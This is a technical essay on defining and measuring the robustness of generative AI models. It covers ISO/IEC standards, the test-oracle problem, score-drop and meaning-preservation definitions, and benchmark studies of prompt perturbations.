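# Defining robust behavior for generators that have many acceptable outputs

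## What robustness standards assume, and why generators do not fit

In machine learning, a system is robust if it keeps working properly when its inputs differ from the ones its developers had in mind. A photograph may be dark or tilted, a recording may have traffic in the background, or a customer may misspell half of a question. Engineers test for robustness by making a specified change to the input, called a perturbation, and comparing the system's output before and after. The change might be a typo, a paraphrase or a changed fact. The comparison is easy for a system that sorts images into categories, because if a picture of a car still shows a car after the change, the system should output "car" both times.

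A generator is a model that produces open-ended output such as text, code or images, usually by random sampling. The large language models behind chatbots are one example. A robustness test that compares replies before and after a change to the input does not work for generators, because many different replies to one request can be good, and the same model can reply differently to the same request from one run to the next. A changed reply is therefore not evidence of a fault. Researchers have proposed testing whether something else stays the same: a score, the meaning of the answer, a relation between answers, compliance with a set of rules, or the probabilities with which the model gives each answer. They disagree about how to account for chance, which changes to the input should change the answer, who should judge the output, and how to treat dialogues and agents.

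### The local definition

Write $f$ for the network, $x$ for an input, $d$ for some measure of distance between inputs, and ε for a small tolerance. The network is locally robust at $x$ if

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \varepsilon, \quad f(x') = f(x).$$

A local robustness property requires every input close enough to an original input to give the same output as the original. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2023) give an example in part 2 of their series on the robustness of neural networks. If a network correctly classifies a photograph as a car, the property can require the network to classify every image made by rotating the photograph up to 5 degrees as a car too. This guarantee covers only that photograph and those rotations of it. A global property would hold over all possible inputs,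 but engineers check local properties more often because they are easier to specify.

The definition requires the output to be constant but not correct, so a network that outputs "car" for every image satisfies it. Correctness enters only through the starting point, which in the ISO/IEC example is an image that the network already classifies correctly.

The formula rests on three assumptions. The first is that each input has one output, as the notation $f(x)$ implies. ISO/IEC models a classifier as a mathematical function that takes pixel intensities, computes a probability for each class on a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest probability. Like a generator, this classifier computes probabilities, but its last step discards them and keeps only the label.

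Robustness standards also assume that two outputs can be checked for equality. This requires no interpretation when the outputs are labels from a fixed list.

The remaining assumption is that distance corresponds to difference in meaning, so that anything within ε of a car is still a car. Even for images, this depends on how distance is measured. Rotating a photograph by 5 degrees changes the value of nearly every pixel, so the rotated copy is far from the original when compared pixel by pixel. The example works because someone who knows what cars look like chose to measure distance by angle of rotation and kept the angle small. A half turn changes a handwritten 6 into a 9. ISO/IEC acknowledges part of the difficulty in its discussion of global properties, noting that meaningful input values are harder to define when the individual features of an input have no meaning of their own.

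### What the standards ask for

The series takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which defines robustness as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The draft of part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) repeats this wording. The definition does not include a requirement that the output stay unchanged. That narrower idea appears in the parts of the series that specify what to measure.

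Part 1, a technical report from ISO/IEC (2021), gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023) covers formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. The engineer models the network, states the requirement mathematically, and runs a solver or similar tool, which returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Part 2 describes four properties that an engineer can state this way and notes that others may be identified later.

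| Property | Question | Example from ISO/IEC | What the tester needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same while the input varies? | One classification holds for every input in the domain | The expected output |
| Sensitivity | How far does the output move while the input varies? | A numerical estimate stays within a threshold | The threshold |
| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most, and in what order? | The wheels matter most in identifying a vehicle | An expected order, or a method for judging one |
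| Reachability | Can an agent that uses the network get into a certain set of states? | A collision avoidance system never reaches a collision | A model of the environment |

Stability applies the local definition to a whole domain, the set of inputs the developer intends the network to handle. ISO/IEC recommends it for any decision that a neural network handles, such as classification, but adds the condition that the criterion "relies on pre-existing information of the expected output". It suits domains in which the tester already knows that the right answer stays much the same. ISO/IEC advises against it for chaotic systems, where small changes in the input should lead to large changes in the result, except to compare one network with another.

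Sensitivity is less strict because it allows the output to change. But the change must be measured on a scale, so ISO/IEC considers sensitivity best suited to interpolation and regression, where the output is a number. A change in an estimated temperature can be measured in degrees, but there is no comparable unit for the difference between two paragraphs of advice.

The notes to the definitions of stability and sensitivity also distinguish two kinds of input change, noise and informative changes. A stable network is less likely to change its output when the input change is noise. The note on sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its output when the input change is informative, which contradicts the definition of sensitivity and appears to be a drafting error. Either way, part 2 gives much more guidance on outputs that should stay the same than on outputs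 that should change.

The treatment of relevance comes closer to the problem of generators. ISO/IEC accepts that two networks can give very different relevance results and that experts may find both acceptable. It even suggests that the experts vote to settle disputes. But these disputes are about how much each input influences a single output. Reachability, which concerns sequences of actions and so bears on AI agents, also allows for chance. In an environment that evolves randomly, the criterion becomes the probability of reaching the states in question. The randomness is in the environment, though, and the network can still be an ordinary function.

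Part 3 covers statistical methods rather than proof. Its December 2025 draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, defines stability narrowly, as the ability to "produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". For robustness in the broad sense, the draft leaves open whether the system should keep its output unchanged under a perturbation or take account of the change and produce a different output within a given limit. The answer depends on the system and on how precise the assessment has to be, so the organisation running the assessment specifies the behaviour it expects before testing begins, where its method requires that.

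The draft describes two main ways to measure robustness. In the first, the tester measures performance under normal and abnormal conditions and calls the system robust if the drop is smaller than a threshold fixed in advance. In the second, the tester applies a known perturbation and counts the percentage of cases that fail. The examples of the second method come from CheckList, a procedure for testing language systems that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. A tester swaps neighbouring characters to imitate typos, or adds a random web address to the end of a social media post, and checks that the output does not change. For a system that classifies the sentiment of a text, the tester adds a positive phrase and checks that confidence in the "positive" class does not fall by more than a certain amount. The draft also includes metamorphic testing, which checks how outputs relate when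 the inputs are related in a known way, and which works on data without labels.

One committee could use "maintains performance" and "invariant output" side by side with little conflict because the two nearly coincide for a classifier. Suppose $y^*$ is the only correct label for $x$ and for every $x'$ near it, and suppose the network labels $x$ correctly, so that $f(x) = y^*$. Then $f(x')$ is correct exactly when $f(x') = f(x)$, so the tester can check whichever condition is easier.

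For a generator, the single label is replaced by an acceptable set, meaning all outputs that would count as a satisfactory response to the input. If the perturbation leaves this set unchanged and $f(x)$ is acceptable, then an equal $f(x')$ is acceptable too. Equality is therefore still sufficient, but it is no longer necessary, because the output can change from one member of the set to another with no loss of performance. A tester who requires equality will record this change as a failure. The broad definition still works for generators, provided that someone can measure performance, but the narrow one does not.

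### Where the standards stand now

ISO/IEC closed the vote on the draft of part 3 on 28 April 2026 (stage 40.60), and its catalogue still listed the draft at that stage in June, the latest listing available. The wording may change before publication.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is a separate project on assessing the quality of generative systems that take text prompts and return text. Singapore proposed it, and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. In the proposal, ISO/IEC treats these systems separately because their "output is less bounded and predictable" than that of other AI. The planned document covers red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for prompts that cause bad behaviour, and benchmarking, in which they score the system against criteria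 set in advance. It is meant to be qualitative, and the proposal expressly excludes technical quantities such as a minimum number of prompts, so the document is unlikely to specify how many times to ask a chatbot the same question.

Work on TS 42119-8 began on 12 September 2025, according to ISO/IEC's project record. In June 2026 the project was at stage 20.00, the stage for newly registered projects, and in July the record still listed it as an approved work item. ISO/IEC is also amending its terminology standard to cover generative AI, and the public enquiry on the draft closed in November 2025. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds entries for "generative AI system", "prompt" and "probability distribution", the last of which is needed to define robustness for generators.

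### From one output to a distribution of outputs

A generator is best described as a map from an input $x$ to a probability distribution over possible outputs, $P(y \mid x)$, rather than to a single output $f(x)$. A language model samples from this distribution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and the tokens before it. An early draw can therefore change the rest of the reply.

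In an invented example, a shop takes back unopened goods within 30 days if the customer has the receipt. A customer asks the shop's chatbot about an unopened kettle bought 20 days ago and does not mention a receipt. A tester asks the chatbot the question 100 times in its original wording and 100 times in each of two paraphrases, A and B, then sorts the replies into three kinds.

| Wording | "Yes, with the receipt" | "Do you have the receipt?" | "No" | Acceptable in total |
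|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 4 | 6 | 94 |
| Paraphrase A | 78 | 7 | 15 | 85 |
| Paraphrase B | 60 | 34 | 6 | 94 |

The first two kinds of reply, stating the rule and asking for the missing fact, are acceptable, but "No" is wrong. Paraphrase A produces more wrong answers than the original. Paraphrase B does not, but it shifts a large share of the replies from stating the rule to asking for the missing fact. The definitions disagree about whether B shows a lack of robustness.

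We can't use the local definition to judge any of this. If we treat the counts as the true probabilities and ask the original question twice, the two replies are of the same kind with probability 0.90² + 0.04² + 0.06², or about 0.82. The chatbot therefore violates $f(x') = f(x)$ in roughly 18 cases out of 100 even when $x'$ is identical to $x$. That rate assumes someone has already sorted the replies into three kinds. If we compared them character by character, "yes, with the receipt" and "yes, if you still have your receipt" would be different outputs, and the rate of violation would be much higher.

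Forcing a single output makes it possible to test for equality again, but it can hide a rise in errors. The single output can come from having the model pick the most probable token at every step or from taking the most frequent kind of reply. The chatbot's most frequent reply is "yes, with the receipt" under all three wordings, so it would pass the test, even though customers using the sampling version would get 15 wrong answers in 100 under paraphrase A, up from 6.

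The ISO/IEC draft of part 3 does include one measure based on probabilities, Shannon entropy, among its methods for estimating a network's uncertainty. Entropy is zero when a system always gives the same output and grows as the probability spreads over more outputs. The drafters treat lower entropy as a sign of greater robustness. In the kettle example, the entropy over the three kinds of reply is about 0.57 bits for the original wording, 0.96 for paraphrase A and 1.21 for paraphrase B. B therefore scores worst, though it produces no more wrong answers than the original and fewer than A. A chatbot that refused every return would have zero entropy, the best possible score. Spread is a reasonable warning sign for a classifier with one right answer, but some of a generator's spread is among acceptable outputs, and entropy does not separate that part from the rest.

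Distance works no better than equality. The shop will not take back an opened kettle, so deleting the first two letters of "unopened" should change the answer. Changing "20 days" to "40 days" should also change it, though only one character differs. A paraphrase, however, can replace nearly every word without changing the right answer. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standard discusses language as a domain, but the attribute it offers for bounding that domain is maximum sentence length, which has no bearing on whether the shop owes the customer a refund. A tester who wants a neighbourhood of questions with the same answer has to build it by judging how each edit affects the meaning.

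### The oracle problem

Someone had to fill in the "acceptable" column of the kettle table. In software testing, a test oracle is whatever is used to determine whether an output passes. It can be a label, a program, a person or another model. The oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a system when no reliable and practical oracle exists. Elaine Weyuker described the problem in her 1982 paper "On testing non-testable programs", and Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed the responses to it in 2015.

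For some programs, an oracle is easy to write. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) uses a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, where the right answers are common knowledge. For most real programs, nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) gives compilers, simulators and search engines as examples, and calls the common belief that a program comes with an oracle the "oracle assumption".

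Image classification encouraged that belief. A person looks at a photograph once and records the label "car". The same label then serves for rotated, noisy and darkened copies, and for every network tested on them, because the tester keeps the perturbations small enough for the label to stay true. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) mentions that companies usually rely on outside labelling firms, which can be expensive. But that expense came once, before testing began, and robustness researchers received the oracle as a column in a dataset file. ISO/IEC's terminology calls that column "ground truth" and notes that it need not match the real world.

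The local definition further reduced the need for labels. Once the tester trusts $f(x)$, it acts as the oracle for $f(x')$, so comparing the two requires no label. This is how the oracle problem could go unnoticed in a field that ran millions of tests.

Neither of these shortcuts works for a generator. A label attached to the question cannot settle whether a reply passes, because the next run may produce a sentence nobody has seen before. The first reply cannot serve as the oracle for the second, since two replies can differ and both be fine. The tester therefore has to judge each new reply instead of labeling the input once. Some person or program had to read and sort 300 replies to produce the nine counts in the kettle table.

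Testers of ordinary software have found ways to work without a full oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* describes several. An assertion states a condition that every output must meet. For example, any year that a function reports as a leap year must be divisible by 4. Differential testing runs two programs that should agree and treats a disagreement as a possible bug. Metamorphic testing compares related runs of the same program, using rules called metamorphic relations. Each method yields a verdict without a complete description of correct behaviour, but each has a drawback. The leap-year assertion would miss the error if the function reported 1900 as a leap year, because 1900 is divisible by 4.

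People also disagree about which outputs are acceptable, and a better oracle of the same kind would not remove that difficulty. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* reports an argument that the end user is the only possible oracle for a machine learning system, but end users do not all want the same thing. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) finds in much of the literature an implicit belief that each software system has a single true oracle, perhaps unknown or only partly specified, and calls this "an unreasonable assumption". Software engineering is partly a social process, and one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. In the kettle example, counting "do you have the receipt?" as acceptable was a choice. A shop manager who wants every customer to get the rule in the first reply would count it as a failure. The passing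 totals for the same replies would then fall from 94, 85 and 94 to 90, 78 and 60, and paraphrase B, which had done no harm, would be the worst of the three.

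## Robustness as a maintained score

Under the simplest definition of robustness for a generator, a tester keeps the task's existing metric and limits how far the score may fall under perturbation, as in the first method of the ISO/IEC draft of part 3. Of the five proposals, this is the closest to existing standards. The kettle example used a score of this kind. The tester and the shop manager marked the replies differently, but both judged a wording by how many of its replies passed.

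The main advantage of defining robustness as a maintained score is that the tester can mark each reply on its own, without comparing it to another. The definition also works in principle for models with random outputs, because the score is an average over replies and can be calculated even if the model never gives the same reply twice.

The definition works best when a program can grade the output. For a coding task, the tester runs the generated function against a set of tests, which many different programs can pass. For a mathematics problem, the tester compares the final answer with the known one and ignores the method. The same tests or known answer apply to every paraphrase of the task, just as the label "car" applies to every rotated copy of a photograph. The result is also easy for an assessor to use. A contract can include "accuracy falls by no more than 5 points under typos", and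 two laboratories can both check it.

### Measuring the drop

Let $w$ be a way of perturbing the input, and let $w_0$ mean leaving it alone. The score under $w$ is

$$S(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid w(x_i))}\,[\,m(x_i, y)\,]$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the test items and $m(x_i, y)$ is the mark that the metric gives to output $y$. With a pass-or-fail metric, $m$ is 1 if $y$ belongs to the acceptable set and 0 if it does not, so $S(w)$ is the expected pass rate. The mark depends on the original $x_i$ because the method assumes that the perturbation leaves the acceptable set unchanged.

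Researchers then summarise the change as an absolute drop, a ratio or a spread across wordings:

$$D(w) = S(w_0) - S(w), \qquad R(w) = \frac{S(w)}{S(w_0)}, \qquad \text{range} = \max_w S(w) - \min_w S(w)$$

Some use the standard deviation of $S(w)$ in place of the range. The kettle replies give these results under two answer keys:

| | Only "yes, with the receipt" counts | Asking for the receipt counts too |
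|---|---|---|
| Scores (original, A, B) | 90, 78, 60 | 94, 85, 94 |
| Drop under A | 12 | 9 |
| Drop under B | 30 | 0 |
| Ratio under A | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Ratio under B | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Range | 30 | 9 |
| Standard deviation | 12.3 | 4.2 |

The chatbot looks fragile on paraphrase B only under the narrow key. If the contract allows a drop of 10 points, the chatbot fails on both paraphrases under the narrow key and passes on both under the broad one. So applying the definition still requires deciding which replies are acceptable. That decision is built into the answer key, and an assessor who receives only the final percentages cannot see it.

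The choice of formula also affects how robust a model appears. A fall from 90 to 78 and a fall from 20 to 8 are both drops of 12 points, but the ratios are 0.87 and 0.40. Absolute drops favour weak models, since a model that scores 4% cannot lose 5 points. Ratios are unstable when the original score is near zero and undefined when it is zero. The range of scores across wordings is useful when no wording is clearly the original, but it treats gains as instability, so a 10-point gain from a paraphrase produces the same range as a 10-point loss.

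### How much models lose

Work on this question grew quickly around 2023 with studies of prompt formatting. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites one by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which trivial formatting changes shifted accuracy by up to 76 points. Those models are now several generations old, so the number is only of historical interest.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader recent test. It applies 15 kinds of perturbation to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tests eight models. Some perturbations alter words, such as by adding typos, splitting words or deleting function words. Others put quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt, add a persona or an emotional appeal, or use paraphrases from GPT-4o. A perturbation counts as preserving meaning if the right answer stays the same and the question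 still contains the information needed to reach it. A language model judge checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest kinds and found that five broke the question.

The table gives the largest drop within each group for six of the eight models. Scores are averages over the six benchmarks, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
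|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level damage lowered every model's score by several points, while paraphrases made almost no difference except for GPT-5. Even that exception is uncertain, because the 95% interval for GPT-5's paraphrase loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase written by a language model may make a question easier by standardising its language, in which case the small losses overstate the models' robustness. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of all eight, so the pattern across perturbations may apply to them better than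 the exact sizes of the losses.

A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That percentage exaggerates the effect, because one swap between neighbouring models counts as a change even though it still gives a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means identical rankings). Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation produced average correlations of about 0.88 to 0.91, but padding with blank lines reordered the models substantially, lowering the average to 0.63.

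To separate hard questions from unlucky phrasing, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the results. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the test item and $P$ the perturbation. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{difficulty of the items}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{effect of phrasing}}$$

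Suppose a model answers two questions, each in two wordings. If it always gets one question right and the other wrong, all the variance comes from difficulty. If it gets the first right only in wording 1 and the second only in wording 2, all the variance comes from phrasing. Phrasing accounted for about half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

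This share can be high even when accuracy does not drop, so it does not measure lost accuracy. In both versions of the two-question example, the model scores 50% under each wording, but the share due to phrasing is 0% in one version and 100% in the other. The share also depends on the choice of perturbations, since harsher ones raise it, and with one run per prompt it may include some run-to-run noise.

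The largest losses were on code, the kind of task that suits this definition best. On HumanEval, a benchmark that runs generated Python functions against tests, word-level perturbations cut Qwen3-32B from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the prompt's split words into their programs, and a Python variable name can't contain a space, so the failures were real and not scoring errors. But a HumanEval prompt is itself the start of a Python function, so splitting its words may break the code that the model has to continue. This makes "meaning-preserving" a doubtful label here, because a stray space that a human reader can ignore can stop the code from running.

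### When the scoring causes the drop

A score can also fall because the answers were marked wrongly. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that this explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on three multiple-choice and three open-ended benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates changed the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format, but not the question. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not explain differences in their scores.

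Hua and colleagues then scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, without using a written reply. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it counted shared words, so "fifty years" got only half marks if the key had "50 years". The other method used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a judge. It received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

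On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under rigid marking, depending on the template. The standard deviation fell from 0.28 under rigid marking to 0.005 with the judge. A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced almost the same figure. The deviation also fell for an older model, Llama 2 7B, from 0.14 to 0.02.

Rankings also became steadier, though less uniformly. Among the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for GPQA Diamond with the judge, but that figure includes three commercial models as well, and a wide gap in ability between two groups of models keeps much of a ranking the same across templates.

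On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the judge and the rule-based program both gave a rank correlation of 0.96. The program there simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. So the fault lies with crude matching, which a careful program can avoid. The judge was always given the correct answer in these experiments, and marking without one is harder.

One study attributes prompt sensitivity to the models and the other to the marking, but both can be right because they perturbed different things. Hua and colleagues rewrote the instructions around an intact question, whereas Romanou and colleagues often damaged the question itself, with a default setting that gives each word a 50% chance of a typo. A model can handle reworded instructions and still do worse when the question is damaged. On rewording, where their tests are most similar, the studies mostly agree that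 the effect on average accuracy is small, but some models lose more. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points on ARC questions after paraphrasing.

Scoring probably also explains some of the losses in Brittlebench, which extracts each answer from a tag in the model's output and gives no credit to answers without the tag. In an analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out the questions where their program could not extract an answer. The average loss from typos, deleted function words and extra spaces was then 2.8 points, while the main results show losses of 4.3, 4.6 and 6.5 for the same perturbations. The analysis pools individual questions and the main results average over benchmarks, so extraction failures may account for only part of the gap.

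An earlier version of Brittlebench, from March 2026, scored the open-weight models by the probabilities of the answer options. Padding with quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 2.6 points in that version and by 21.6 in the current one. For Qwen3-4B, padding with blank lines lowered the score by 11.9 points in March and now raises it by 0.4. Other details of the setup may also have changed, but differences this large make the padding results hard to attribute to the models alone. The drop from typos looks more genuine, since it appears in every model and remains when failed extractions are excluded. Having a judge mark the Brittlebench outputs again would directly test how much of each drop comes from the scoring method.

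### What a steady score can miss

A model can satisfy a limit on the drop in its score even if it performs badly. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks with carefully checked paraphrases. The smallest, Qwen3 0.6B, got 0.0% of SimpleQA's factual questions right in both the original wording and the paraphrases, so its drop is zero and it passes any limit. Its behaviour still varied with the wording. On 9% of the questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across wordings, which at zero accuracy means the model switched between answering wrongly and not attempting an answer.

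The obvious fix is to add a minimum score. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, used a similar pair of criteria when choosing tasks for their experiments. They kept a task only if perturbations reduced the model's performance by more than 1% and its balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was at least 70% on clean prompts. An assessor judging robustness could instead require a minimum score on the perturbed inputs and set a maximum drop.

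A minimum score does not help when failures cancel out. Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, both before and after Faghih and colleagues took the most common verdict across wordings, yet the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions. Some of those differences were between a wrong answer and no attempt, but scores also hide disagreements with stronger models and on mathematics. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on MATH-500 by both methods, and the results differed on 9.7% of the problems.

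The data from Hua and colleagues show the same pattern. Human annotators marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions, and the verdict depended on the template for 14% of the questions, though the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of the sampled questions changed verdict at least once. Hua and colleagues take the other 73% as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. That is a fair reading for someone comparing models, but a customer whose wording leads to a wrong answer isn't helped when someone else's wording leads to a right one. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports the same weakness in language model judges, which can agree well with people on average while changing their verdicts on individual items.

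Faghih and colleagues propose counting a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every wording. In the two-question example, this strict accuracy is 0% for the model whose successes depend on the wording and 50% for the other, so it distinguishes the two models, which the drop cannot do. An assessor can still set a threshold for strict accuracy. But it can only fall or stay level as the tester adds wordings, so two results are comparable only if the testers used similar sets of paraphrases.

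All of these repairs assume that the task has a metric, and much open-ended work has no agreed one. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026), which covers systems that generate text, images, music, video, motion and 3D objects, found that one measure of quality can improve while another stays the same or gets worse. People may prefer a system's new outputs even though they match the request no better, and training for a higher reward can make the outputs for one prompt more alike. A perturbation could likewise leave one score steady and lower another, so the verdict would depend on which score the tester had chosen. The kettle question was a mild case, with one shop rule and three kinds of reply. A condolence letter has no tests to run and no final answer to match, so a tester who wants a score has to ask people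 or a judge to rate it.

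## Robustness as unchanged meaning

A condolence letter has no answer key, but a reader can usually tell whether two letters express the same thing. Some researchers therefore stop marking each output on its own and compare outputs with each other. They call a generator robust if inputs with the same meaning get outputs with the same meaning. Let $E(a, b)$ hold when two texts $a$ and $b$ mean the same. The requirement is then

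$$\text{if } E(x, x'), \text{ then } \Pr\,[\,E(y, y')\,] \ge 1 - \delta, \qquad y \sim P(\cdot \mid x),\quad y' \sim P(\cdot \mid x')$$

where δ is the share of mismatches the tester will accept. This has the same form as the local definition, but sameness of meaning replaces both the distance between inputs and the equality of outputs.

The test needs no correct answer, so it also works on unsettled questions, and the model can word its replies in any way. It can also reveal differences that a score doesn't show. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) observe in *POSIX* that accuracy cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer for every wording of a question from one that gives a new wrong answer each time.

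The tester can decide before the test whether two questions mean the same thing. But the replies are new on every run, so the definition is only as reliable as the method for comparing their meanings.

### Comparing words and embeddings

The simplest methods count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the texts. Suppose the kettle chatbot gives these replies, each seven words long:

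- "You can return it with the receipt."
- "You cannot return it with the receipt."
- "Yes, if you kept proof of purchase."

The replies with "can" and "cannot" share six words and score 0.86 for word overlap, though one allows the return and the other refuses it. "You can return it with the receipt" and "Yes, if you kept proof of purchase" tell the customer much the same thing, but they share only the word "you" and score 0.14. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) describes how word overlap misses paraphrases and barely penalises a change of meaning when the words stay the same.

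Sentence embeddings cope better with rewording. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the tester computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Texts on the same subject tend to get similar vectors, so a sentence and its negation can score high even though they differ in meaning. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave a tie. One model gave the negation a cosine of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

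Cao then ran the comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs. For pairs that people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer than the other sentence in 52% of cases, averaged over the models. For pairs rated above 0.8, the negation was closer in roughly a quarter of cases. *Sentence Smith* (2025) reports a similar rate from a different test, in which embedding models erred in 29% of cases with negation and about 9% of cases where a word was replaced with a more general one.

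Cosines are also hard to compare across models. Some pairs that people rated below 0.2 got cosines above 0.6 from every model in one family, so a threshold that suits one embedding model may accept nearly every pair with another.

Embedding similarity may also miss changed quantities. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that numbers that share digits often get more similar embeddings than numbers that are close in value. Changing "30 days" to "300 days" in a reply could therefore look like a small edit. The test used numbers on their own, and *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) argues that numbers inside sentences matter more in practice because their interpretation depends on the surrounding words.

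BERTScore compares texts token by token. A language model gives every token an embedding that reflects its context. Each token is then matched with the most similar token in the other text. If $u_i$ are the token embeddings of the original reply $y$ and $v_j$ those of the new reply $y'$, then

$$P = \frac{1}{|y'|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

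Precision $P$ falls when the new reply adds material, and recall $R$ falls when it leaves something out. BERTScore requires a reference text and depends on the model that supplies the embeddings (*Rethinking Communication Metrics*, 2026). In a robustness test, the original reply can serve as the reference, so the tester still doesn't need a correct answer.

BERTScore averages over tokens, so a single "not" has little effect on it. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence, but "not" is one of the most common words in English. *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark in which models write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, gave models sound evidence in one condition and evidence that the researchers had negated in another. Average BERTScores against the reference conclusions were similar, ranging from 0.835 to 0.855 with sound evidence and from 0.840 to 0.845 with negated evidence.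 In four of the six model setups, the conclusions from negated evidence scored slightly higher.

Embedding-based scores can miss omissions in the same way. If a reply drops only "within 30 days", its precision stays high and its recall falls only a little. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of turning brain signals into text, warns that these scores can penalise dropped content too lightly. In that study, fixed outputs that ignored the brain signal still received a non-trivial BERTScore.

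### How closely the scores follow human judgment

*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these scorers with the judgments of 2,976 people. The prompts were 50 reading-comprehension questions from the CoQA dataset and 50 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. For each prompt, one of three small open-weight models produced ten answers. At least five people rated the similarity of each distinct pair of answers on a six-point scale. The table gives the scorers' rank correlations with those ratings, with ranges running from the lowest to the highest of the three models.

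| Scorer | All pairs | CoQA questions | Real user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings (cosine) | 0.75 | 0.53–0.91 | 0.51–0.70 |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.74 | 0.55–0.84 | 0.57–0.63 |
| ROUGE (word overlap) | 0.73 | 0.65–0.89 | 0.52–0.64 |
| BERTScore | 0.71 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.57–0.60 |

Counting shared words did about as well as comparing embeddings. BERTScore did slightly worse here than BLEU and ROUGE, although *COMPASS* (2026) repeats the common view that it follows human judgment much better than either. Wu and colleagues conclude that automatic measures differ meaningfully from human ratings and recommend more human evaluation.

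The overall correlations may even overstate how well the scorers work. Removing duplicates and pairs of identical answers left only 2,938 of the 4,500 pairs, and any scorer gets identical answers right. The answers were also short, averaging 53 tokens.

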